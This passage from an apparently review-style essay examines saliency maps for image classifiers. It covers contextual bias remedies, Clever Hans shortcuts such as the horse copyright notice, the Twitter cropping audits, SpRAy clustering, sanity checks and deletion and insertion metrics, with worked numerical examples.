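This loss is high when the maps for "skateboard" and "person" are both bright in the same place. Training lowers it by moving the maps apart, but nothing in the formula requires the "skateboard" map to end up on the skateboard. They therefore added a second term, $L_R$, which penalises any change from the maps of a standard tagger trained beforehand. The full loss is

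$$L = \lambda_1 L_O + \lambda_2 L_R + L_{\text{BCE}}$$

where $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the usual binary cross-entropy and the two $\lambda$s are weights.

An invented photo with three cells (board, rider and sky) shows how much these weights matter. Suppose the standard tagger's "skateboard" map has the values 2, 3 and 0 in those cells, so most of it lies on the rider. Its "person" map has the values 0.5, 4 and 0. The overlap between the two maps is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 4 = 13. The table compares three possible "skateboard" maps, with the same "person" map, $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ and the cross-entropy left out.

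| New "skateboard" map | Overlap | Change from old map | Loss, $\lambda_2$ = 0.01 | Loss, $\lambda_2$ = 0.1 | Loss, $\lambda_2$ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (2, 3, 0) | 13 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| All on the board (5, 0, 0) | 2.5 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 6.25 |
| All on the sky (0, 0, 5) | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

The map on the sky has the lowest loss with the smallest weight, and the map on the board has the lowest loss with the middle weight. With the largest weight, the map stays where it was.

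Kim and colleagues had much the same problem. With the published weights of 0.1 and 0.01, their maps shrank to small spots far from the objects. They tried six values for $\lambda_2$ and got the best results with 0.1, ten times the published value.

The second term also has a drawback. It keeps the new maps close to the standard tagger's maps, which may already highlight the rider, so it partly preserves the bias that the first term is supposed to remove.

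### Feature splitting

The second remedy does not involve the maps. The last layer of the network produces 2,048 numbers for each photo, and each tag score is a weighted sum of them. Singh and colleagues split these numbers into two halves. When a training photo shows skis without a person, they replace the second half with its recent average, so the tagger can learn from that photo only through the first half. Training uses both halves for all other photos, and the finished tagger uses both for every photo.

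They also give the rare photos more weight in training. The weight is the square root of the number of photos with the companion divided by the number without it, with a minimum of 3. For skis it is $\sqrt{2180/29}$, or about 8.7.

### Scores with and without the companion

To score a tag, Singh and colleagues ranked the test photos by the tag's probability and computed the average precision, which is high when photos that contain the object rank above those that don't. They did this separately for objects with and without their companion. Liang, Tureci and colleagues later reran the same methods in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* (2026). The table gives the mean over the 20 objects in each study, in percent.

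| Method | Without companion: Singh | Kim | Liang | With companion: Singh | Kim | Liang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.5 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 64.8 |
| CAM loss | 26.4 | 26.9 | 25.1 | 64.9 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Feature splitting | 28.8 | 28.1 | 26.8 | 66.0 | 64.8 | 64.1 |
| Tenfold weight on photos without companion | 30.4 | 28.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 59.9 |

The gap of about 40 points between the two conditions exaggerates the bias, because average precision depends on how rare the object is. Kim and colleagues count 984 test photos of skis with a person, 9 of skis alone and 39,511 without skis. Suppose a tagger picks out a third of the ski photos in each condition, along with 10 photos that have no skis. Its precision is 328/338, or 97 percent, for skis with a person and 3/13, or 23 percent, for skis alone, although it recognises skis equally well in both. Comparisons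 between methods within one condition don't have this problem.

In all three studies, the CAM loss helped less on objects without their companion than feature splitting, which lets the tagger use context when it is present. In the original study, the CAM loss also lowered the score more when the companion was there, by 1.3 points compared with 0.2 for feature splitting. Singh and colleagues suggest that the area around the companion contains useful evidence about the object, which the CAM loss discourages the tagger from using.

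I would be cautious about that lesson, though, because the two methods differ in more than their treatment of context. Feature splitting also gives extra weight to the rare photos, which the CAM loss does not. When Kim and colleagues removed the extra weight, the score without the companion fell to 23.6, just below the standard tagger's. Using the extra weight without the split gave 24.0, so the method needed both.

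Much of the difference also comes from three objects. In Singh and colleagues' results, feature splitting raised the score for skis without a person from 2.8 to 27.0, for baseball gloves from 12.3 to 34.0 and for skateboards from 14.8 to 34.4. On the other 17 objects, the average gain was 1.2 points with feature splitting and 1.3 with the CAM loss. The test set has only 42 photos of those three objects without a person. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with newly trained taggers, but they tested them on the same photos.

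On PASCAL, a smaller photo collection, Liang and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally. On images where the object appears without its usual companion, the CAM loss scored 60.6, feature splitting 60.1 and the standard tagger 57.6. Most of the companions in PASCAL are backgrounds, such as road for cars and water for boats.

Liang and colleagues also found that the bias ratio can improve while the tagger gets worse. Feature splitting lowered the ratio for 8 of 14 COCO-Stuff objects, yet mean average precision across the 14 fell slightly both with and without the companion. The ratio falls whenever the probabilities with the companion drop proportionally more than those without it. In the invented ski example, if the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.5 with the companion and from 0.4 to 0.3 without it, the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.7, though both probabilities would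 be worse.

Their own remedy was to change the training photos, using an image generator to make 96,000 pictures of objects without their usual companions, such as a handbag with no person. This raised the tagger's score on COCO-Stuff to 29.5 without the companion and 66.4 with it, without any constraint on the tagger's maps.

### Unusual scenes

Singh and colleagues also tested their taggers, without further training, on UnRel, a collection of photos of odd combinations such as a dog riding a bike. The standard tagger scored 42.0, the one trained with the CAM loss 45.3 and the one trained with feature splitting 52.1. Kim and colleagues found the same order, with scores of 43.0, 46.8 and 49.9.

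These averages cover only three objects, with 198 photos of cars, 12 of skateboards and 11 of buses. In the reproduction, the scores for cars were within 2 points of one another, and both remedies did slightly worse than the standard tagger on buses. The improvement came from the 12 skateboard photos, where the scores were 14.5, 28.2 and 36.7.

### Did the maps move?

In the examples Singh and colleagues print, the standard tagger's map for "skateboard" highlights the person, while the map from the tagger with the CAM loss highlights the skateboard. Kim and colleagues saw the same tendency in some photos. But in photos that only the tagger with the CAM loss got right, they found the two taggers' maps nearly indistinguishable, so a viewer could not have told from the maps which tagger had recognised the object.

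The maps of the two halves in feature splitting were clearer. In both studies, the first half's map tended to highlight the object, such as a handbag, and the second half's map its companion, such as the person carrying it.

Higher scores did not always produce correct tags. Among the test photos of skateboards without a person, Kim and colleagues found one that feature splitting got right and the standard tagger got wrong, and 11 that both got wrong. For microwaves without an oven, the counts were 3 and 131. A tagger's average precision rises when it ranks such photos higher, even if the probability remains too low for it to apply the tag.

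### Tags without a place

Singh and colleagues could not use the CAM loss for attributes because many attributes have no clear location. One of their datasets, Animals with Attributes, has labels such as "smelly", "timid" and "domestic".

Feature splitting doesn't require a location. Singh and colleagues tested it on DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photos, by measuring how often the tagger's top three attributes included the correct one. Feature splitting raised this rate from 4.9 to 9.2 percent in photos without the attribute's usual companion, and from 17.8 to 20.1 percent in photos with it. Kim and colleagues confirmed the improvement, but in their tests, simply giving the rare photos ten times the weight did far better, reaching 29.5 percent without the companion and 43.6 percent with it.

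On Animals with Attributes, the original study reported a small gain on images without the companion, from 19.4 to 20.8, but Kim and colleagues found a small loss, from 19.5 to 19.2.

### Killer whales and coasts

Katzman and colleagues also cite *Right for the Right Reason* (Jia, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) as an example of work with saliency maps. Jia and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish jaguars from killer whales, using 2,524 photos of each, and it classified 92 percent of new animal photos correctly. They then tested it on photos of forest paths and coasts, counting "jaguar" as the right answer for a forest path and "killer whale" for a coast. It got 79 percent of them right, although it had been trained only on photos labelled as animals. A second network, trained only on the scenes, classified the animals with 88 percent accuracy.

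Each test used 100 photos, 50 per category, so the 79 percent has a margin of error of about 8 points, which leaves it far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The network had evidently learned features that also distinguish backgrounds such as water and foliage. Some of these features could also belong to the animals, since a large dark shape on a blue background may resemble both a whale and a rocky coast.

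Jia and colleagues used adversarial training to remove the background information. A single set of layers supplies features to two classifiers, one for animals and one for scenes. The scene classifier learns to tell coasts from forest paths, while training adjusts the shared layers to make that classifier fail. A setting called $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how much this goal counts relative to recognising the animals.

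The animal classifier's accuracy had dropped from 92 to 64 percent by the time the scene classifier's had fallen to nearly 50 percent. Jia and colleagues take this drop as evidence that the network had relied on the background. That is probably part of the explanation, but the training may also have removed features of the animals that happen to help classify scenes. The accuracy rose again at the highest settings of $\alpha$, which they could not explain.

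Jia and colleagues compared activation maps at $\alpha$ = 0 and $\alpha$ = 0.8. For killer whales, the brightest areas moved from the water to the animal's body. For jaguars, the bright areas were spread across the picture at both settings, with only some sign of a stronger response on the body. They suggest that coasts resemble the backgrounds of whale photos more closely than forest paths resemble those of jaguar photos.

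For each animal, the paper prints the three examples whose two maps had the lowest correlation. Because these are the photos in which the map changed most, they don't indicate how often it moved onto the animal. The maps also show the strongest response of the shared features, not the contribution to a particular tag, so a bright area may have had little effect on the answer.

### Training with boxes

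Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used bounding boxes in the training loss. The loss rewarded maps with a high share of their energy inside the box, so the tagger could use any part of the object. Some earlier losses had rewarded maps that filled the box evenly, including the background inside it. Training with the new loss concentrated the maps more on the objects, and it could also improve accuracy on bird photos whose backgrounds no longer matched the training set.

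Better maps don't reliably lead to better predictions. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training set, most of the sick patients had been X-rayed from one direction and most of the healthy ones from the other. The test set reversed this. The standard network had learned to use the direction to make its predictions, so its AUC was 0.20, far below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

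One remedy penalised gradients outside the area that doctors had marked. It raised the IoU between the saliency map and the marked area from 0.10 to 0.17, the best of any method, but its AUC was only 0.49. Another penalised the network when its internal values differed between the original X-ray and a copy with the unmarked area scrambled. Its AUC was 0.68, but its IoU was 0.08, slightly lower than the standard network's. In a similar experiment with enlarged hearts, both remedies improved both the maps and the predictions. These are small medical datasets with extreme differences between training and test data, so results may differ for everyday photos.

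### Newer models

Newer models still depend on the things that usually appear with an object. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared COCO photos that pair an object with a typical companion, such as a toaster with a microwave, to photos that pair it with an unusual one, such as a car. Across five families of models, scores were 5 to 11 points lower with the unusual companion. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a similar model trained on about five times as many images.

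Photos with unusual companion objects could be harder for other reasons, so Gairola and colleagues also generated artificial scenes. They tested DINOv3, a recent vision model they trained further on COCO. Its score for recognising objects fell from 92 with no companion to 48 with four unusual ones. With typical companions, it fell only from 91 to 89.

In an early version of the test, people named the main object in 98 percent of scenes where it appeared alone and 97 percent of scenes where it appeared with things that never accompany it in COCO. DINOv3's accuracy fell from 98 to 67 percent. When its training included photos with extra objects pasted in, it recognised 96 percent of the main objects in the unusual combinations.

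Gairola and colleagues measured recognition without saliency maps, so their results don't show which regions the models used. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows some maps for CLIP. In one example, the map for "boat" also covers the boat's surroundings. In photos dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus, the map for "person" falls outside the large object, in seemingly random places that contain neither the person nor anything that usually accompanies one.

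## What can be learned by looking at what lies in the most salient region?

Looking at the most salient region can reveal that the system bases a tag on something nobody thought to draw a box around, such as a copyright notice in the corner of a horse picture. An overlap score can't reveal this, because if 40 percent of a map's energy lies inside the horse's box, the score is the same whether the other 60 percent lies on grass, a fence or the notice. But people see patterns easily, and what they find depends heavily on which pictures they look at.

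### The horse and the copyright notice

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on the PASCAL VOC photos. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises the textures of many small patches and passes the summary to a simple linear formula. The two recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.6 percent for the network and 80.5 percent for the Fisher vector classifier.

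The two systems' maps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, looked very different. In the example photo, the network's map highlighted the horse. The Fisher vector map highlighted almost only the bottom left corner, where close inspection revealed a copyright notice. The average Fisher vector map over a random sample of horse pictures was also bright in that corner, so the example was not an isolated case.

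Four years later, the same research group returned to the case in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). They named the problem after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated cues. They report that the notice appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures, and that it had been overlooked in a collection of 9,963 photos that people rarely look through in full. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". However, the notice can't explain the classifier's answers on the four fifths of horse pictures that don't have it.

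Inspecting a saliency map is also useful when the most salient region lies on the object. Bach and colleagues compared the average relevance per pixel outside the bounding box with the average inside it. For "sheep", the Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio, which would normally suggest that it relied on the animal rather than the background. But in two example photos, its map followed the texture of the wool, while the network's map followed the sheep's outline. This difference may explain why the Fisher vector classifier was much worse at recognising sheep, with an average precision of 50 percent against the network's 74 percent, though two photos are weak evidence. The ratio could not have revealed the difference, because it only compares relevance inside and outside the box.

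### "Father" and the trouble with chosen examples

Zhang and colleagues built a web tagger whose saliency map for "father" lay mostly on the child. Someone testing this map against a bounding box would draw the box around the man and record a miss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the tagger's use of "father" may depend strongly on the presence of a child.

That reading is plausible. People presumably don't often label a photo of a man on his own "father", so a child in the photo is good evidence for the tag, arguably better than anything about the man's appearance. But the reading is based on one picture, printed to illustrate a new method, with no count of how often the same thing happened in other family photos. Perhaps the child was the easiest person in that picture to recognise.

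Hand-picked examples can make a rare event look typical. If the saliency map for the tag "father" was most salient on a child in only 5 percent of family photos, a researcher who looked through 100 of them would still expect to find about five such cases, enough for a striking illustration.

Looking at too few pictures causes the opposite problem. If a cue appears in a share $f$ of the pictures, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen ones is

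$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

The copyright notice appears in about a fifth of the horse pictures ($f \approx 0.2$), so there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten horse pictures contains it. If a cue appears in only one picture out of a hundred, it takes about 300 pictures to reach a 95 percent chance of including it, and the person looking still has to notice it.

### A procedure for inspection

A researcher can guard against most of these problems by making the main decisions before looking at any maps:

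1. Draw the photos at random from all those that received the tag. Picking them afterwards, by how interesting their maps look, defeats the purpose.
2. Fix the saliency method and the threshold, so that every photo has a salient region chosen by the same rule.
3. Make a control for each photo by taking the outline of another photo's salient region and laying it over this one.
4. Show coders the photos with one outline at a time, real and control outlines mixed together, and ask them to name what is inside. The coders shouldn't know the tag. A coder who knows that it is "man" may report a beard where another would report a shadow.
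5. For each kind of content, compare how often the real outlines landed on it with how often the control outlines did, counting only photos that contain it.

Suppose 80 of 200 photos tagged "man" contain a snowboard, and the real outline falls on the board in 36 of them and the control outline in 12. The salient region then falls on the board in 45 percent of the photos that contain one, three times as often as the control. Dividing by all 200 photos would lower the figure to 18 percent by including photos with no snowboard. Borrowed outlines are a fairer control than random points because they keep the usual size and position of a salient region, including any tendency to lie near the middle.

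The same count for another tag is also useful. If the most salient region for "woman" also contains a snowboard 45 percent of the time, the system probably isn't using the snowboard to tell the two tags apart.

Two coders should name at least some of the same regions, because "board", "boots" and "bindings" may describe a single blob. Raw agreement is too generous a measure, since coders who both write "person" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two coders agree on 85 percent of the outlines and chance alone would produce 40 percent, kappa is

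$$\frac{0.85 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.75$$

A low value usually means the regions are too vague to name, which is useful to know before using them as evidence.

### What inspection might reveal about harm

Katzman and colleagues give three hypothetical examples of how saliency maps might be used to study harm to social groups. Adding a comparison can turn each example into a test.

The first example concerns stereotyping, meaning over-generalised beliefs that help keep some groups below others. A tagger wrongly applies "man" to a picture of people of other genders, and the saliency map highlights a truck. This example has some support from real models, since the maps Burns and colleagues made peaked on trucks more often for photos of men than for photos of women. A researcher would want to know whether the map also highlights trucks when the tag is right, and whether the tagger applies "man"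 more often when a truck is present.

In the second, about demeaning a group, the tagger focuses on facial features when it applies "janitor" to a picture of a person of colour. The natural comparison is with pictures of white people tagged "janitor". If the map highlights their faces just as often, the tagger may be using faces to find people in general. Even if it doesn't, the map can't show which aspect of the face mattered.

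The third is an example of erasure, or failing to recognise a group. The tagger ignores wheelchair users when it applies the tag "people" to a group photo. The tag is correct, so counting errors would not reveal the problem. However, the tagger may need only one or two people to apply the tag, in which case the map will leave out others in the photo whoever they are. Evidence of erasure would be that the map leaves out wheelchair users more often than people of similar size and position who are standing or sitting in ordinary chairs.

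Katzman and colleagues also warn that the choice of measurement doesn't reveal which harm the researcher had in mind. A face highlighted for the tag "janitor" could equally be evidence of stereotyping or of demeaning, so they ask researchers to name the harm.

### Twitter's image cropper

In 2020, Twitter used a model to choose which part of a tall or wide photo to show as a preview, and users complained that it sometimes cropped pictures of women to their bodies instead of their faces. The model was a gaze predictor rather than a tagger, so its heatmap showed where people were expected to look. The case is still instructive because two teams tried to find out what lay at the map's highest point and came away with very different impressions of the model.

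In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) randomly selected 100 photos of women and 100 of men from a collection of celebrity pictures. They used only tall photos with more than one salient region, so the model could choose something other than the head. In each group, at most three crops missed the head. Those crops centred on things like a badge or the number on a sports jersey, for both genders. The researchers concluded that the model may not encode a male gaze, but called the analysis preliminary.

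Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, started from crops that users had complained about. Many were of photos from red-carpet events, where celebrities pose before a wall of logos, so the team collected 336 full-length photos of women at such events. They labelled the crops by hand and judged that 138, or 41 percent, resembled a male gaze.

The two results can both be right, since the 3 percent figure is for celebrity photos in general and the 41 percent figure is for photos in front of logos. Prabhu and colleagues also found that the saliency map's highest point in the bad crops lay on a logo or a fashion accessory, much as Twitter's researchers had suspected. In other photos it lay on a logo near the face, and the crop looked fine by luck. The rate of bad crops also varied between events, from 19 percent at one Emmys to 79 percent at one ESPYs, a sports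 award show.

Neither sample is enough to tell whether the model treated women differently. Prabhu and colleagues had no photos of men in front of the same walls, and Yee and colleagues had too few bad crops to compare. The teams also had different concerns. Yee and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, were explaining why the model chose a spot, but a woman whose preview shows her chest has reason to object even if the model chose that spot because of a logo. Yee and colleagues seem to have accepted much of this, since they recommended dropping this kind of cropping.

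### Sorting maps into groups

No one can look at every map for a large photo collection. Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. It computes a map for every photo of one class, shrinks all the maps to the same small size, and measures how similar each pair is. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give a common formula for the similarity of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

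$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical maps have a similarity of 1 and very different ones have a similarity near 0, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls. These similarities form a table $S$, which is used to compute the eigenvalues of $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ holds the total of each row of $S$. The number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates the number of groups.

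In an example with four "horse" maps, two highlight the horse and two highlight the notice. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.05 between maps from different pairs. If each map's similarity to itself is left out, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1.91 and 1.91. The large jump after the second eigenvalue suggests two groups. A person still has to look at the pictures to see what the groups are and name them.

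Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" maps. Maps in one group highlighted horses and riders, and maps in another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups highlighted the copyright notice, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

They also found that their neural network had learned to use plain blue borders as a sign of "aeroplane", which they had missed when they looked through maps by hand for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other photos, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. This cue wasn't in the original photos, so nobody could have drawn a box around it there. Changing the way the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output.

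Later researchers often skip the eigenvalue count and look at the maps as points on a plane. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) flattens SpRAy's intermediate coordinates into a plot for visual inspection, using t-SNE or UMAP, two programs designed to keep similar items close together.

### How well does the sorting work?

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on networks that they had deliberately trained on misleading data. In most of their datasets, they paired a misleading cue with the label in nearly all of 1,000 images, leaving only 10 images in each of the rarest combinations of cue and label. They then checked whether SpRAy could separate images with the cue from images without it.

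SpRAy worked almost perfectly on artificial pictures of a small square, where the cue was the brightness of the background, but it did worse on faces. In one test, a network had to recognise smiling, and smiling faces usually had a bold watermark while the others usually had a faint one. Ten unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 images in that category, but only 6 of them belonged there. This is a poor result for a cue so similar to the copyright notice, though the comparison is inexact because the notice is either present or absent, while every face had a watermark.

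In another test, the network had to recognise blond hair, and the intended misleading cue was gender. Delzer and Bender got no usable grouping by gender. The maps often fell into groups by background colour instead. The researchers suspect that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their sample, but they couldn't check because they had no labels for the backgrounds. If they are right, the method had found a second misleading cue, which is what a researcher with no cue in mind would want.

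The sorting also needed a lot of human help. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, and the usable ones came from outlining clusters by hand on the flattened picture. UMAP tended to split one large group into several, which could make a single pattern in the network's behavior look like many. The choice of layer mattered most. Maps that looked sensible to a person didn't reliably sort well. Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for when they adjusted these settings, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would get the same results.

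### Giving the regions names

SpRAy compares maps position by position. Hinns and Martens (2025) argue in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* that it would therefore split maps highlighting the same watermark into several groups if the watermark's position varied between images. The two groups for the copyright notice, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures, fit that argument well.

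Their alternative names the regions first. A segmentation program outlines parts of each photo, such as "eyes" or "ears", and the method averages the saliency map over each part:

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{p \in M_i} A_p$$

Here $M_i$ is the set of pixels in part $i$ and $A_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$. The parts of each photo are then ranked by this average, and the ranks are averaged over many photos. In a test with watermarked photos, the watermark had an average rank of 1.9, compared with 5.6 for the next-highest part.

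Hinns and Martens also applied the method to VGG16, a well-known image classifier, using 100 photos for each of three classes. For chihuahuas, the eyes ranked first, followed by the nose and ears. For fire engines, the result depends on how the method treats missing parts. The program found a siren in only 21 photos, and in those the siren's average rank of 2.5 was the best of any part. If the siren is ranked last in every photo without one, it drops to seventh place, behind wheels, windows and the ladder. They report both figures because a cue that matters a great deal in a few photos is easy to overlook in the second ranking.

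In the zebra photos where the program found stripes, they ranked only about sixth on average, behind the ears and eyes. The network may still have used stripes, because a zebra's ears and head are striped too. Averaging per pixel also favours small parts. If the eyes cover 20 pixels with a total value of 60, and the body covers 500 pixels with a total of 500, the eyes score 3 and the body 1, although the body holds most of the map's value.

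The method's main weakness in discovering unexpected cues is that somebody has to name the parts. Hinns and Martens asked ChatGPT for twelve parts likely to be typical of each class and then edited the lists. A list of typical horse parts would include the mane and hooves but probably not a copyright notice. The segmentation program can choose its own parts, but it may not pick out a small line of text either. One safeguard would be to add a row for everything outside the named parts. If that row ranked high, a person could check those photos for anything missing from the list.

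## Does the map show what the model actually used?

A saliency map sometimes shows what the model used, but its overlap with a box around the named object can't establish this. A low score could mean that the map is inaccurate or that the model didn't rely on the object, and researchers have used the same score to test for both. Zhang and colleagues used the pointing game to compare saliency methods. They assumed that the network relied on the named object, so they counted a miss against the method. Burns and colleagues counted a miss against the model instead, because they were comparing captioning models and assumed that the maps were accurate.

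Some algebra makes the problem clearer. Suppose a model relies on the person in a share $u$ of photos. The map's peak hits the person in a share $a$ of those photos and a share $b$ of the others. The overall hit rate is

$$h = u\,a + (1-u)\,b$$

The 2018 baseline had a hit rate of 37 percent with Grad-CAM. Here $a$ is the hit rate when the model relied on the person, and $b$ is the hit rate when it didn't. If $b$ is 20 percent, about what a random point scored, then the model relied on the person in 24 percent of photos if the maps are good ($a$ is 90 percent) and in 57 percent if they are coarse ($a$ is 50 percent).

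A high score can be just as uninformative. If a method highlights people regardless of what the model does, $a$ equals $b$ and $u$ drops out of the formula. Such a method could score 80 percent on a tagger that relied only on snow. Estimating $a$ and $b$ requires evidence other than the box.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that the map of a trained network should at least differ from the map of the same network with random weights. They took Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output to the input. After each step they made new maps and compared them with the originals.

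Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation hardly did, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two kinds of map together. (In an erratum on *sanity checks saliency*, the study's code page, the researchers withdrew an earlier statement that guided backpropagation did not change at all.)

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test on networks trained with shuffled labels until they got more than 95 percent of those labels right. Such a network has memorised its training images and can only guess on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it.

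Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. This method multiplies each pixel's difference from a blank image by the average gradient along the path between the two images. After several steps of randomisation, a bird's outline was still visible in the map, but the signs of the values were no longer related to the original ones. The multiplication explains much of why the outline remained. If an image shows a digit with pixels of 1 on a background of 0, almost any set of gradients produces a map in the shape of the digit.

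Saliency maps can also show outlines when a convolutional network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3×3 filter, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. The gradient is uniform in flat areas, where these units are all in the same state, and changes at edges, where the pattern of active units changes. A snowboarder with a sharp outline against the snow could therefore stand out on some maps whatever the tag.

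### The dispute over the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a trained and an untrained network can produce similar maps that are both right. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so an untrained network may respond to it too. They designed tasks where the correct maps for the two networks would differ. In one, a network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its guided backpropagation maps looked clearly different from an untrained network's. In another, each image joined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while the untrained network's maps covered both photos.

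Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed these checks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but doubt that the checks are strict enough to rank methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem. Researchers often compare the maps using structural similarity (SSIM), which works patch by patch. One of its factors is

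$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that returned fresh noise every time would get nearly the best possible result. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and on this measure those of the scrambled Inception network stayed among the closest to the originals, together with those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's pass therefore depends on which comparison one trusts.

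Binder and colleagues also argue that an accurate map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so the lake should stay dark on the map. In ResNet-34, which has connections that bypass each block of layers, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so an accurate map should also change only partly.

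The researchers' own occlusion test, which blurred patches in the order the map ranked them, gave a conflicting ranking of the methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient.

If a saliency map stays the same when the whole network is randomised, that is still a serious warning, at least on a task where the correct map should change. A map passes the check if it changes, but passing is weak evidence because noise passes too.

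### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test alters the image rather than the network:

1. Rank the regions of the image from the highest map value to the lowest.
2. Blank out the top region, for example with grey or a blur.
3. Run the model again and record the tag's probability.
4. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is blank.
5. Plot the probability against the share of the image blanked out, and measure the area under the curve.

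A deletion test removes regions from the image in the order the map ranks them, starting with the most important, and plots the model's probability for the tag after each removal. If the top-ranked regions are the ones the model used, the probability falls early and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the regions in the same order, so a large area is better.

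In a hypothetical example, a tagger gives "man" a probability of 0.9 for a snowboarding photo divided into four equal regions. Map A ranks the board first, followed by the rider, the snow and the sky. Map B has the same order except that the rider comes before the board.

| Regions changed | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B | Insertion, map A | Insertion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
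| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Area under the curve | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.650 | 0.700 |

Map A scores better on the deletion test and map B scores better on the insertion test, and both results are correct for this tagger. Removing the board lowers the tagger's score for "man" more than removing the rider does, but the rider alone produces a higher score than the board alone.

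### Blanked-out images are unfamiliar

A tagger has probably never seen a snowboarder with a grey rectangle covering the board. If the tag's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, part of the fall may happen because the picture is unusual rather than because the board is hidden. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that even careful alterations can take an image outside the range the network has learned, and that nobody knows in advance which replacement for the removed pixels avoids this.

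One precaution is to blank out random regions of the same size for comparison. *AnswerMap* did this with a current vision-language model and 800 questions about everyday photos, greying out the eighth of each photo that scored highest on the map. Greying out the regions chosen with its own maps changed 22.4 percent of the previously correct answers, compared with 18.2 percent for occlusion maps. Maps from the best attention layer led to changes in only 3.0 percent, fewer than the 4.5 percent for random regions. On questions about text in photos, blurring the regions instead of greying them out changed each result by at most 1.3 percentage points. For this model, at least, the choice of region seems to have mattered much more than how it was obscured.

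Tomsett and colleagues describe another remedy, called remove and retrain. Researchers blank out the highest-ranked pixels in all the training images and train a new network on the result. Because the new network is used to blanked-out images, a large loss of accuracy means the missing pixels held useful information. But the procedure evaluates a saliency method as a whole, not the map of one photo. It also measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

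### Can the scores be trusted?

Tomsett and colleagues tested whether deletion scores are consistent enough to choose between saliency methods. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and made maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods and an edge filter. They then altered up to 100 pixels, one after another, and averaged the fall in the network's confidence:

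$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

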